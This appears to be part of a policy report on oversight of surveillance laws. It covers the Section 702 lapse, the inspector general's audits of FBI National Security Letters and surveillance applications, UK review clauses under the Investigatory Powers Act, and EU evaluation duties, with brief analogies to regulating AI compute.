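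Even if the Constitution allows Congress to protect board members from removal, the judges must still decide whether Congress did so. In November 2026, a lawyer for Felten and LeBlanc told the appeals court that Congress had shown its intention to protect them when it moved the board out of the President's office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). This is a reasonable inference, though Congress could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence on removal. The court had not ruled by early December. A victory for the two men might not restore a working board, because their terms have kept running during the case.

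### Congress lets Section 702 expire

Congress failed to agree on what to do about Section 702. The administration wanted an 18-month renewal without changes. Some Republicans joined many Democrats in asking for stronger privacy protections, including a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

- **17 April 2026:** The House rejected a five-year renewal with some changes, and 20 Republicans helped block the 18-month version. It then agreed to extend the law to 30 April, as Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, reported.
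- **29 April:** The House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement. It would have required lawyers to approve searches and made deliberate misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. Republican leaders had also attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate's majority leader had repeatedly ruled out.
- **30 April:** Congress passed a 45-day extension instead, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).
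- **5 June:** The Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the House bill.
- **11 June:** The House failed to pass another short extension before leaving for a recess. Section 702 expired the next day.

The board's 2026 report does not seem to have helped the administration much. The board's staff praised Section 702 and reported that the reforms were working, but the House rejected a clean renewal two weeks later. Anderson's report on relocating terrorism suspects had quietened a similar argument in Britain, where politicians from three parties trusted him. In America, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator and longtime critic of the programme, told colleagues not to fall for the board's report. Other events mattered more. Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems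 Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

Collection continues, however, because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March 2026 and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, even after the statute lapses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey existing directives and keep their protection from lawsuits. In November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared companies might stop cooperating.

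The sunset clause therefore pressured Congress without immediately cutting off intelligence. This compromise is sensible, but it also made the deadline easier for legislators to miss. Even a complete lapse would not necessarily leave the government with less power. In June two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to replace the lost surveillance authority. Rules that the President writes alone could give Americans less protection than the expired statute did.

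After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new Congress took office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned officials that a renewal in early 2027 would look very different. Some Republicans hoped to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. More than 25 civil society groups opposed this because legislators might not get a separate vote on requiring warrants. The demand for warrants is older than the board's 2023 report, but the board's majority had backed it after seeing the classified evidence.

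A court could also impose a warrant requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, a federal district court in New York was the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's messages. The case went to an appeals court.

By early December 2026, negotiators had not announced whether the defence bill would include Section 702. The court's approval runs until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wants to collect from American companies.

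## US inspector general audits of National Security Letters and surveillance applications

Unlike the privacy board, an inspector general needs no quorum, and has a standing office of auditors, investigators and lawyers who can keep working when their chief leaves. The inspector general of the Department of Justice (DOJ) oversees the FBI, which is part of the department. In 2006 Congress ordered this office to review the FBI's use of National Security Letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval.

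### National Security Letters

A National Security Letter is a written demand from the FBI for records held by a phone company, bank, internet provider or credit agency. The FBI can use one to obtain a list of someone's calls, the name behind an email address or a history of bank transactions, but not the contents of calls or messages.

When Congress created the first National Security Letter powers in the 1980s, the records had to concern a foreign power or its agent, and only senior officials at FBI headquarters could sign the letters. The Patriot Act of October 2001 required only that the records be relevant to an authorised investigation of terrorism or espionage, and it let the head of any of the FBI's 56 field offices sign. Agents who suspected one man could therefore ask for the records of people he had phoned, and then of people those people had phoned. By its own count, the FBI made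 about 8,500 requests in 2000 and 39,000 in 2003.

The USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006, renewed these wider powers. It also required the inspector general to audit National Security Letters issued in 2003 and 2004 by March 2007, and those issued in 2005 and 2006 by the end of 2007. The audits had to examine whether the letters were effective and whether they had been used improperly or illegally.

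### How the 2007 audit worked

Glenn Fine, then the inspector general, chose to include 2005 in the first audit. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security Letters* (2007) reports that his staff interviewed more than 100 FBI employees and visited field offices in New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco, four of the eight offices that had made the most requests. The auditors examined 77 case files and up to five letters in each, 293 letters in all. They checked whether each letter complied with the law, the Attorney General's guidelines and the FBI's own rules, and whether the company had sent only what the letter asked for.

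They then looked for the same letters in the headquarters database that the FBI used to compile its figures for Congress.

| What the auditors compared | What they found |
|---|---|
| Case files with the database | 17% more letters, and 22% more requests, in the files than in the database |
| Letters with the law and guidelines | 22 possible violations that nobody had reported to FBI lawyers, spread over 17 of the 77 files (22%) |
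| Case files with the FBI's internal rules | At least one breach in 46 files (60%) |
| The database with reports to Congress | Almost 4,600 requests left out because staff entered them late, and 477 because of wrong or blank entries |

The auditors had to start from the files, because checking every entry in the database would not have shown that other letters were missing from it.

The FBI's figures showed 143,074 requests from 2003 to 2005, which the inspector general considered significantly too low. The yearly totals were also a poor guide to how many people the letters affected. Much of a jump in 2004 came from nine letters in a single investigation, which the FBI used to request subscriber information for 11,100 phone numbers. In 12% of the files, the database listed the person under investigation as a foreigner when the file showed an American or presumed American. The opposite error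 never appeared, and the database used "non-US person" as its default for many requests. Congress was therefore likely to underestimate how often the letters concerned investigations of Americans.

Over the same three years, FBI staff across the country had reported 26 possible violations to headquarters lawyers. The auditors found 22 in 77 files. Ten of these were mistakes by companies, which had typically sent too much information, and several of the FBI's were minor paperwork errors. Among the more serious ones, agents in a counterintelligence case demanded full credit reports, which the law allowed only in terrorism cases.

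Congress had also asked whether the letters worked. FBI staff called them "indispensable", but the bureau did not label information that came from them, so the auditors could not tell how often that information reached prosecutors. The privacy board could later test the phone records programme more thoroughly because officials could point to particular cases.

The auditors had picked the 77 files by judgement, not at random, so the 22% figure might not hold for the whole FBI. The bureau then drew its own random sample of 10% of national security cases from 2003 to 2006. Fine (2008), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that FBI inspectors had found violations at a rate of 9.43%, compared with 7.5% in his sample. The inspectors counted at least 640 possible violations, which suggested as many as 6,400 in total. Staff had previously reported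 fewer than 2% of those in the sample.

Even the random sample probably missed some possible violations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) reports that Fine's staff re-examined files that FBI inspectors had cleared in three field offices and found 15 more possible violations. Having an outsider repeat part of an agency's internal review makes that review much more useful.

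The same method would work for a requirement to report large AI training runs. An auditor could sample cloud providers' billing records and check whether the regulator had received a report on each run above the threshold. This would be harder than auditing the FBI, whose files the government already held.

### Exigent letters

The worst abuse that Fine's office uncovered was the FBI's use of "exigent letters", which bypassed National Security Letters. In these letters, the FBI told phone companies that it needed records urgently and had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. Agents in New York began using them after the attacks of September 2001, and the practice spread in 2003 to a new headquarters unit that analysed phone records. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, reported that the unit had issued at least 722 of them by November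 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers.

Many of these letters did not concern an emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena. The 2007 auditors drew a random sample of 88 letters and checked the supporting documents for the first 25. They could not confirm for any of these that the FBI had sent prosecutors a subpoena request before issuing the letter.

Employees of three phone companies worked inside the unit's office, with access to their companies' databases. One senior official compared this arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". The employees sometimes wrote the letters and gave them to FBI staff to sign. Often FBI staff used no letter and instead asked for records in conversation, by email or on sticky notes, or looked at an employee's screen. In two investigations of leaks to the press, the FBI obtained reporters' phone records without the Attorney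 General's approval. One set of records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until Fine's investigators established that the bureau had obtained it improperly.

FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004 and failed to stop them. In 2006, after the inspector general's staff began asking questions, officials issued 11 "blanket" National Security Letters to cover records they already had, although the law does not allow retroactive letters.

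A sample of field office files was not designed to expose a headquarters unit that kept few records. The 2007 report described the use of exigent letters only in general terms, and the 2008 report announced a separate investigation into who was responsible. That investigation led to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010).

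In 2007 the inspector general's auditors found that confusion and carelessness lay behind the violations in their sample. They found no intentional violations and no sign of criminal misconduct. The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007), issued the same day, emphasised this point. It was a fair defence of the field offices, but it is much less convincing for the exigent letters. When investigators asked staff why they had issued letters mentioning subpoenas that they knew nobody had requested, some replied that they had inherited the practice or assumed that someone else had approved it. The inspector general blamed failures of management at every level of the FBI. His evidence did not establish a plan to evade the law, but some staff evidently knew that the letters were untrue.

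### What the FBI changed

After the March 2007 report, the FBI banned exigent letters and moved the phone company employees out of its offices. It trained its agents, built a new system for issuing and counting National Security Letters, and set up a compliance office. It also deleted records for almost 20% of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters. The audit deserves most of the credit, because the use of exigent letters had continued despite nearly two years of advice from the FBI's own lawyers, and no court had ruled against it.

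Other problems were harder to fix. The lawyers who checked letters in each field office reported to the head of that office, who signed the letters, and some lawyers were reluctant to object. The FBI had not resolved this a year after Fine first raised it. The department also had not settled how to limit the storage of records obtained through the letters. The FBI kept these records indefinitely, even when an investigation had cleared the person concerned. Officials withdrew their first proposal on storage after Fine's staff found it inadequate.

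### Applications to the surveillance court

While investigating exigent letters, Fine's staff also checked 37 related applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. They found five misstatements in four sworn declarations, all about how the FBI had obtained phone records. The Justice Department concluded that none was material, meaning important enough to have affected the court's decision. Almost a decade later, the inspector general's office found far more serious problems.

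The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires the FBI to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The FBI must show probable cause to believe that the person is working for a foreign power. The person does not know about the application, and usually nobody argues against it, so the judge relies on the FBI to disclose facts that weaken its own case.

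In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and renewed it three times. Inspector General Michael Horowitz reported in December 2019 that the four applications contained at least 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had given another American agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer altered an email about Page's relationship with that agency and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

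Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the orders, but he considered the bureau's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department then conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause.

Horowitz next examined whether the Page case was exceptional. The FBI's Woods procedures require agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. Horowitz's auditors chose 29 applications about Americans and other US residents from eight field offices. They published early results in a March 2020 memorandum and completed the audit in September 2021.

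| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| March 2020: supporting files that the FBI could not produce | 4 of 29 |
| March 2020: files with apparent errors or unsupported statements | All 25 that auditors examined, with about 20 problems each on average |
| September 2021: breaches of the Woods procedures | More than 400 |
| Errors that the department reported to the court | 209 |
| Errors that the department considered material | 4 |

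The numbers fall so sharply partly because each stage counts something different. A statement without a supporting document in the file breaks the procedures, but it may still be true, and the FBI could often find support for it elsewhere. If an application says a suspect flew to Vienna on 3 May and the ticket is for 4 May, the statement is wrong, but the error is material only if the case for surveillance depends on the date.

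The final figure suggests that most of the errors would not have changed the court's decisions on these orders, but the department that had submitted the applications also decided which errors were material. The Woods procedures also check only what agents include in an application, so they would not have caught the FBI's failure to mention Page's dealings with the other agency. Justice Department lawyers later began checking some applications for omissions too.

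Horowitz criticised the FBI and the department for public statements that played down the risk. His auditors had also found that supporting files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications the court approved between January 2015 and March 2020.

### Required and voluntary reviews

Congress required the 2007 and 2008 audits of National Security Letters and parallel audits of orders for business records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. No statute required the 2010 investigation of exigent letters or the audit of the 29 applications. Fine and Horowitz started these because earlier work had raised concerns. Horowitz also chose to investigate the Page applications after the Attorney General and members of Congress asked him to.

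The combination of statutory and voluntary audits worked well. The statutory audits required the FBI to open its files on a subject that few people outside government could examine, and the voluntary ones followed up on the findings. Fine might have stopped at a general description of exigent letters if he could have done only what the reauthorisation required. But a reviewer with complete freedom might never have looked at National Security Letters.

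### Did the audits narrow the powers?

The audits mainly made the FBI follow existing rules. Congress kept the loose "relevant" standard for National Security Letters even after reading that agents had violated it. It narrowed the power in 2015 by requiring each letter to identify a particular person, account or similar target. But that change was part of the USA FREEDOM Act, a response to Edward Snowden's leaks, so the audits contributed little to it.

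The exigent letters investigation may have encouraged a wider reading of the law. After seeing a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI claimed for the first time that companies could lawfully hand over certain phone records voluntarily, without a legal demand or an emergency. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues binding legal advice to the executive branch, agreed. Fine could not publicly identify the legal authority because it was classified, and he urged Congress to consider the consequences. The FBI replied that it did not currently intend to use the full extent of this authority. Congress might not have learned of the argument without the audit, which may also have given the FBI its reason to make it.

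The Section 215 audits had a different weakness. Fine's auditors checked whether the FBI had followed the rules as the government and the surveillance court understood them, so even a proper audit could approve a programme that rested on far too broad a reading of the statute. Fine told Congress in 2008 that his office had identified no illegal use of the power in 2006. In May 2006, the court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under Section 215, a programme that the privacy board's majority declared unlawful in 2014.

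There is a stronger case that the Page report restrained the FBI. The bureau had relied partly on research by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, which Hillary Clinton's campaign had helped fund. In 2024 Congress restricted the use of press reports and political organisations' research in applications to the surveillance court. This followed directly from the problems Horowitz had described, but it left the probable cause standard unchanged.

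The report also made many Republicans more hostile to surveillance law. The wider version of Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, and the House abandoned a bill to revive it in May after President Trump threatened a veto. Horowitz had not recommended letting it lapse. Some of the report's influence therefore came from anger over one case, Page's, and affected a power that the FBI had not needed to wiretap him.

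### The 2025 audit of Section 702 searches

The April 2024 law that renewed Section 702 gave the inspector general 545 days to audit the FBI's searches for Americans' messages. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) found that the FBI had adopted all the required reforms and no longer appeared to be making improper searches on a large scale. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. The inspector general thought it particularly useful that agents now had to get approval, write down their reasons and actively choose to search Section 702 data.

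The deadline left time to examine only one year of searches under the new law, so the inspector general would not conclude that the improvement would last. His staff also relied on other people's checks much more than the 2007 auditors had. They used the decisions of Justice Department lawyers, who review every search that the FBI logs as concerning an American, rather than assessing any searches themselves.

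Those lawyers are experts, but even reviewing every logged search, rather than a sample, cannot detect searches that are missing from the log. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches about Americans that the FBI identified and the lawyers reviewed. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* objects that this rate leaves out searches that agents made with the database's filter. The lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, but the FBI did not disable it until early 2025, and the lawyers lacked the data to check its past use. The objection is correct about the percentage, because nobody knows how many unlogged searches there were or how many broke the rules.

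Earlier work by the inspector general came closer to questioning the scope of the power. The privacy advocacy group EPIC (2022) highlighted an audit that found FBI and Justice Department lawyers disagreed about when agents could search Section 702 data. A senior department official thought the FBI's approach was much too broad. An auditor who reports such a dispute reveals a change of interpretation, even if the auditor has no power to settle the dispute.

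The 2025 audit may also have helped block an expansion. The law lets either a supervisor or a lawyer approve a search about an American, but the FBI had chosen to require a lawyer for most of these searches and was considering letting supervisors approve them too. After reading a draft of the audit, the FBI told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that its leaders had recently decided against the change for the time being. The timing alone does not show that the audit was the reason.

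In 2020, Attorney General William Barr ordered the creation of an internal FBI audit office to carry out routine checks on national security powers. The office was always understaffed, and in March 2025 its employees learned that it would become part of another division and lose its senior post. Its head resigned the next month. The inspector general recorded these events and warned that the FBI needed to maintain strict internal controls.

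### The January 2025 dismissals

Four days after his second inauguration, President Trump began removing inspectors general. He did not give Congress the notice or the detailed, case-specific reasons that the law requires. The White House sent the officials only short emails citing "changing priorities". Those removed included the inspectors general of the Defense, State and Treasury departments.

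Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, was not among them. His report on the Page applications had pleased many of Trump's allies, which may be why he kept his job. He left in mid-2025 to become inspector general of the Federal Reserve. William Blier was leading his former office as Acting Inspector General when it released the Section 702 audit that autumn (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025).

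The dismissals still matter for an office that escaped them, because its inspector general now knows that he can lose his job overnight if he angers the President, and that a court may rule the removal unlawful without reinstating him. Any effect on what inspectors general choose to investigate would be hard to prove. It would be greatest for voluntary reviews, because nobody notices if they never begin. A statute that requires an audit by a certain date gives an inspector general a reason to carry it out even if he fears dismissal.

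The Section 702 audit gives no clear sign of such timidity. Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, declined a voluntary interview about his role in approving sensitive searches. The inspector general's office decided not to try to compel him, explaining that he had taken up the post in March 2025, only weeks before the period under review ended. This explanation is reasonable, and the office put his refusal on the record. The office also completed a major audit after losing its leader, while the privacy board lacked a quorum.

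## Review clauses in UK law

British law usually leaves the review of a rule to the department that made or runs it, whereas Congress gave its audits of National Security Letters to an inspector general who had not issued any of them. Parliament can write a review clause into a particular Act, as it did in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Since 2015 it has also required ministers to plan reviews of many of the regulations they make under Acts. Since 2008 governments have promised to send Parliament a memorandum on how most new Acts have worked, usually three to five years after they become law.

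| Arrangement | Who writes the review | Who checks it | If it is late or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause in an Act | Whoever the Act names, often a minister | Parliament, if it chooses to | Depends on the Act |
| Post-implementation review of regulations | The department, or sometimes a regulator | The Regulatory Policy Committee, for the more costly measures | The regulations stay in force, and the committee names the department |
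| Memorandum on an Act | The department | A House of Commons committee, which may hold an inquiry | No legal penalty, because no statute requires the memorandum |

The memorandum gives MPs a starting point, but a busy committee can decide not to pursue it.

### Reviews of regulations

Sections 28 to 32 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* apply when ministers make regulations that impose requirements on businesses or voluntary bodies. A minister must either include a review clause or publish a statement that one would not be appropriate, for example because the economic impact is too small to justify a review. The duty does not cover taxes, procurement, grants or rules that will expire within five years. The first report is due within five years and later ones at intervals of no more than five years. Each report must address four questions:

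- What was the regulation meant to achieve?
- How far has it done so?
- Are those aims still appropriate?
- If they are, could a less burdensome regulation achieve them?

None of these questions directly addresses whether the regulation now covers people ministers never had in mind. Suppose a regulation makes data centres above a certain size keep customer records, and cheaper equipment then brings thousands of small firms above that size. The department could truthfully report that the regulation had met its aims. The question about burdens might reveal the growth, but only if officials had counted the firms.

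A British compute threshold would probably come under this duty if ministers set it by regulation, but not if Parliament wrote it into an Act. Regulations remain valid even if the minister ignored the duty to include a review clause or publish a statement, and the Act that created the duty sets no penalty for a late review. Someone affected could in principle ask a court to order the review, but the main pressure on departments has been embarrassment.

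### The backlog

The Regulatory Policy Committee is a group of outside economists and other experts who check the government's analysis of regulations. After years of complaining about missing reviews, it published a league table of late departments in April 2025. At the time, 85 reviews were overdue, according to its *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025). Its later updates, *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) and *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), record a rapid improvement that then stopped.

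| Department | April 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Business and Trade | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Housing, Communities and Local Government | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Science, Innovation and Technology | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Treasury | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All departments | 85 | 47 | 47 |

Publicity achieved more in eight months than the legal duty had on its own, but its effect varied by department. Transport and Environment accounted for most of the fall in outstanding reviews, while Housing completed none and set itself a deadline of November 2026. Other reviews kept falling due, including four of the five that Business and Trade had outstanding in May.

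The number of overdue reviews can also fall without a review taking place. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then responsible for AI policy, published one overdue review, but another left its list because new legislation had taken effect. The committee reports how many reviews are late but not how many were due, so its totals do not give a completion rate. The government warns that the data in its own tracker, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2025* (2025), are not definitive. In November 2025 the tracker still listed a review of 2016 regulations on fracking in protected areas as outstanding, about four years after the usual deadline.

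### What happens after a review

The Regulatory Policy Committee received only seven reviews in 2024–25, from three departments, according to its *Corporate Report*. It judged 70% of all submissions that year fit for purpose at the first attempt, but most submissions were assessments of proposed rules.

A good rating from the Regulatory Policy Committee means that the evidence supports the review's recommendation, not that the regulation itself is good. In February 2026 the committee approved a review of Britain's medicines regulations that the medicines regulator itself had led (*RPC opinion human medicines post implementation review*, 2026). A regulator knows its own rules better than most outsiders, but it has an interest in finding that they work.

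The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) reports "many cases" in which a department had good evidence for changing a regulation and did nothing. It gives no number, and the committee's annual report does not count how many reviews led to repeal, amendment or no change. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether a department with no backlog of reviews acts on their findings.

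The committee wants each recommendation for change to have a timetable, a named official or team, and a way of tracking progress. The proposals are sensible and cheap, but departments are free to ignore them. So far, the changes of 2025 and 2026 have mainly made late reviews more visible. The Department for Business and Trade began collecting figures from other departments every six months, although it also sponsored the committee and had overdue reviews of its own. The government's target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25% gives departments another reason to finish reviews, but it focuses them more on paperwork than on who a rule covers.

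### The Home Secretary reviews surveillance law

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 followed Anderson's *A Question of Trust*. Its review clause, section 260, required the Home Secretary to prepare one report on the Act's operation about five and a half years after it became law. She had to take account of any report by a parliamentary committee, publish her own and lay it before Parliament. The clause did not require her to consult the public or appoint an outside reviewer. It set a deadline for preparing the report but not for publishing it.

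Officials prepared the report between May and November 2022. The Home Office then declined to answer questions about its duty to review the Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Experts concerned over silence around government obligation to review UK surveillance laws*. The department published the report in February 2023. No parliamentary committee had chosen to write a report. The contributors named in the acknowledgements all came from public bodies, most of which used the powers or supervised their use.

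The Home Office (2023) judged the Act against its original aims. It found that the first, bringing scattered powers into one statute, "has been achieved", though passing the Act had largely accomplished this. It also thought the Act had strengthened oversight, citing the regular reports of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who supervises the use of these powers. But it argued that some safeguards were now "inhibiting" the intelligence agencies, especially the rules on bulk personal datasets, a power Anderson had examined in 2016.

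Some of the most important safeguards added since the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 came from litigation. In 2018 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by Liberty, that police needed independent approval to obtain certain communications records when investigating serious crime. Parliament then created an office to give that approval. In 2022 the court extended a similar requirement to the intelligence agencies. The government had to accept these rulings whether or not the Act contained a review clause.

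The Home Office reported evidence of spreading use, but treated it mainly as an operational matter. Public authorities expected their requests for communications records to keep rising, and said one reason was that the new approval office answered so reliably that investigators were more willing to ask. Police may have been solving more crimes, or they may have begun to request records in cases where they once managed without them. The Home Office did not test which explanation was right.

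It also found confusion about which companies the Act covered. The Act's wide definition of a telecommunications service could include online shops, most of which did not think they provided such a service. The Home Office was concerned that this made routine police requests more bureaucratic. A reviewer looking for scope creep would also have asked whether Parliament meant surveillance law to apply to shops. Cloud oversight could have the same problem if a definition written for large computing providers also covered ordinary web hosts.

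Anderson had said that creating a power over internet connection records needed a compelling case. The best evidence for widening that power came from a trial in which the National Crime Agency used the records to look for people visiting websites that existed solely to supply illegal images of children. It identified more than 120 suspects, and the authorities could confirm that they already knew about only four of them. The result is impressive, but the test was unusually favourable because visiting such a site is suspicious in itself, whereas visiting a popular messaging service reveals very little.

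### Anderson's second look

In January 2023, before the report came out, the government asked Anderson to examine the changes the Home Office wanted. Section 260 did not require this review. His terms of reference said his work should inform a possible package of legislation, so ministers had largely chosen the direction before he started. He had three months for the work, and he published less detail about the proposals for consultation than he wanted to.

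Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, made 18 recommendations. He called them "running repairs" and thought they would leave the Act's main protections intact. He supported the main Home Office proposals but attached conditions to two of them:

- **Less sensitive datasets:** The agencies wanted lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, which might include published news articles. Anderson agreed, provided that a judge first approved each category of data, or any dataset that did not fit an approved category.
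- **Internet connection records:** The Home Office wanted to make it easier to use these records to find unknown suspects. Anderson would have allowed this only for the intelligence agencies, and only for national security and serious crime.

Campaigners also wanted the review to consider stronger oversight. Privacy International asked for judges to decide whether a warrant was necessary and proportionate, instead of reviewing the minister's decision. Liberty wanted the agencies to be required to tell the public about systemic breaches of safeguards in bulk surveillance. It pointed out that details of MI5's data-handling failures had emerged only because the government had to disclose them in court. Anderson agreed that the Commissioner's office needed enough resources and should assess the human rights effects of new systems before approving them. The other proposals fell outside his terms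 of reference, so although he could make detailed recommendations to help the agencies, he could not address their critics' main complaints.

### The 2024 Act

The government introduced a bill in November 2023 and told the UK Parliament that the bill followed the Home Secretary's report and Anderson's review. The bill became the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* the following April.

| Change | Effect | Anderson's 2023 recommendation |
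|---|---|---|
| Lighter rules for datasets with a low or no expectation of privacy | Wider power | Yes, with a judge approving each category |
| Warrants for other bulk personal datasets last 12 months instead of six | Easier use | Yes |
| Internet connection records available for finding unknown suspects | Wider power | Yes, for the intelligence agencies; the Act also includes the National Crime Agency |
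| Companies can be made to keep records on visitors using foreign SIM cards | Wider power | Yes |
| Companies can be made to warn ministers before changing services in ways that might impede surveillance | Wider power | None |
| Agencies can examine bulk datasets held by other organisations, with a warrant approved by a judge | Explicit power with a safeguard | None |
| Other ministers can stand in for the Prime Minister in approving interception of MPs' communications | Easier use | Yes |
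| Deputies for the Commissioner, and temporary judges in emergencies | Keeps oversight working | Yes |
| Notices requiring companies to keep data or maintain surveillance capabilities need renewal every two years | Safeguard | None |

The review clause served mainly as an occasion to expand the agencies' powers. The Home Office used the report to argue for changes the agencies wanted, and most of the substantial ones gave officials more data or made existing powers easier to use. The deputies and temporary judges are useful because they keep oversight working in an emergency, but they do not limit what the agencies may collect. The agencies would probably have asked for new legislation even without section 260, particularly after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the clause may not have caused the expansion, though it did give the government a convenient time to propose it.

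Anderson, not the clause, provided some restraint. The Act requires a judge to approve categories of less sensitive data, as he had recommended, and his recommendation explains that condition at least as well as any court ruling or election. But Parliament gave the National Crime Agency access to the new use of internet connection records, although he had recommended limiting it to the intelligence agencies. The Act also includes a duty to warn ministers about changes to services, which technology companies strongly opposed and Anderson had not recommended.

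Critics also doubt that the new safeguards are clear enough. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* objects that draft codes under the Act left too much room for arbitrary decisions. Section 260 will not require the government to revisit this question, because it required only one report.

### Counting success

A department can easily choose a test that its law is bound to pass. Speech offences are a good example. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence of inviting support for a banned organisation to cover expressing an opinion supportive of one while being reckless about whether this would encourage others to support it. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the speaker had invited support.

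A department reviewing this offence could present a high number of convictions as evidence that the offence was filling a gap, and a low number as evidence that police were using it sparingly or that it was deterring people. A better test would be how many of those convicted had posed a danger that older offences could not address. The department would also need to examine arrests that led to no charge, and ask people whether they had kept lawful opinions to themselves for fear of prosecution.

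## Evaluation duties in EU law and the Data Retention Directive

The European Union usually lets the body that proposed a law evaluate it, much as Britain let the Home Office review its own surveillance law. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and adopt them. When Parliament and the Council want a law evaluated, they usually assign the evaluation to the Commission.

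*Closing the regulatory cycle*, by Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, points out that the Commission may have reason not to evaluate a law, because the results could lead to a repeal or change it does not want. But an evaluation can also help it see where governments are failing to apply the law. The Commission has evaluated spending programmes since at least the 1980s. According to van Voorst's *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (2015), it extended the practice to legislation only after critics complained in the early 2000s that it was not accountable enough.

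### How the Commission evaluates a law

An evaluation clause typically gives the Commission a deadline for reporting to Parliament and the Council, and may list the subjects to cover. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, described what happens next. Officials from several departments steer the work, often with a study by outside consultants. The Commission's guidelines recommend waiting for at least three full years of data, much of which has to come from national governments because they apply most EU law. Since 2015 the guidelines have required evaluations to address five criteria:

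- **Effectiveness:** Did the law achieve its aims?
- **Efficiency:** Were the costs reasonable for the benefits?
- **Relevance:** Do the aims still match current needs?
- **Coherence:** Do the law's parts fit together, and does it fit with other EU laws?
- **EU added value:** Did the law achieve more than national governments could have achieved alone?

An evaluator could mention scope creep under relevance or coherence, but none of the criteria covers it directly, and neither do Britain's four questions for reviewing regulations.

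The Commission has also committed itself to "evaluate first", which means evaluating the existing law and using the results before it assesses the likely effects of a revision. For example, if it wants to lower a size threshold so that a reporting duty covers more companies, it should first find out which companies the old threshold caught and what officials did with their reports. The principle is not legally binding, and the Commission sometimes does the evaluation and the impact assessment at the same time. The auditors warned that doing both at once threatens the evaluation's independence, since officials may already have a proposal in mind.

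The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of all impact assessments and of major evaluations. In 2018 it had seven full-time members, four on secondment from the Commission and three from outside. In 2016 it told officials that a draft evaluation of the EU's nature protection laws needed significant improvement, including a better explanation of why the laws were fit for purpose. The board was questioning the argument for the laws and did not decide whether they should continue. The auditors took its many negative opinions as a sign of independence in practice, but worried that its support staff belonged to the Commission's central administration.

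### How well the system has performed

The auditors examined 133 reviews that four Commission departments had carried out or begun between 2013 and 2016. Forty-nine of these were full evaluations or "fitness checks", which assess several related laws together. The auditors also looked at 34 newer laws to see what reviews they required.

| What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Newer laws with a review clause | 32 of 34 |
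| Reviews that missed their legal deadline | 69 of 85 |
| Average delay for evaluations and fitness checks | Just over 16 months |
| Laws under review that required governments to monitor their effects | 73 of 102 |
| Completed reviews that acknowledged limits in their data | About two-thirds of 80 |
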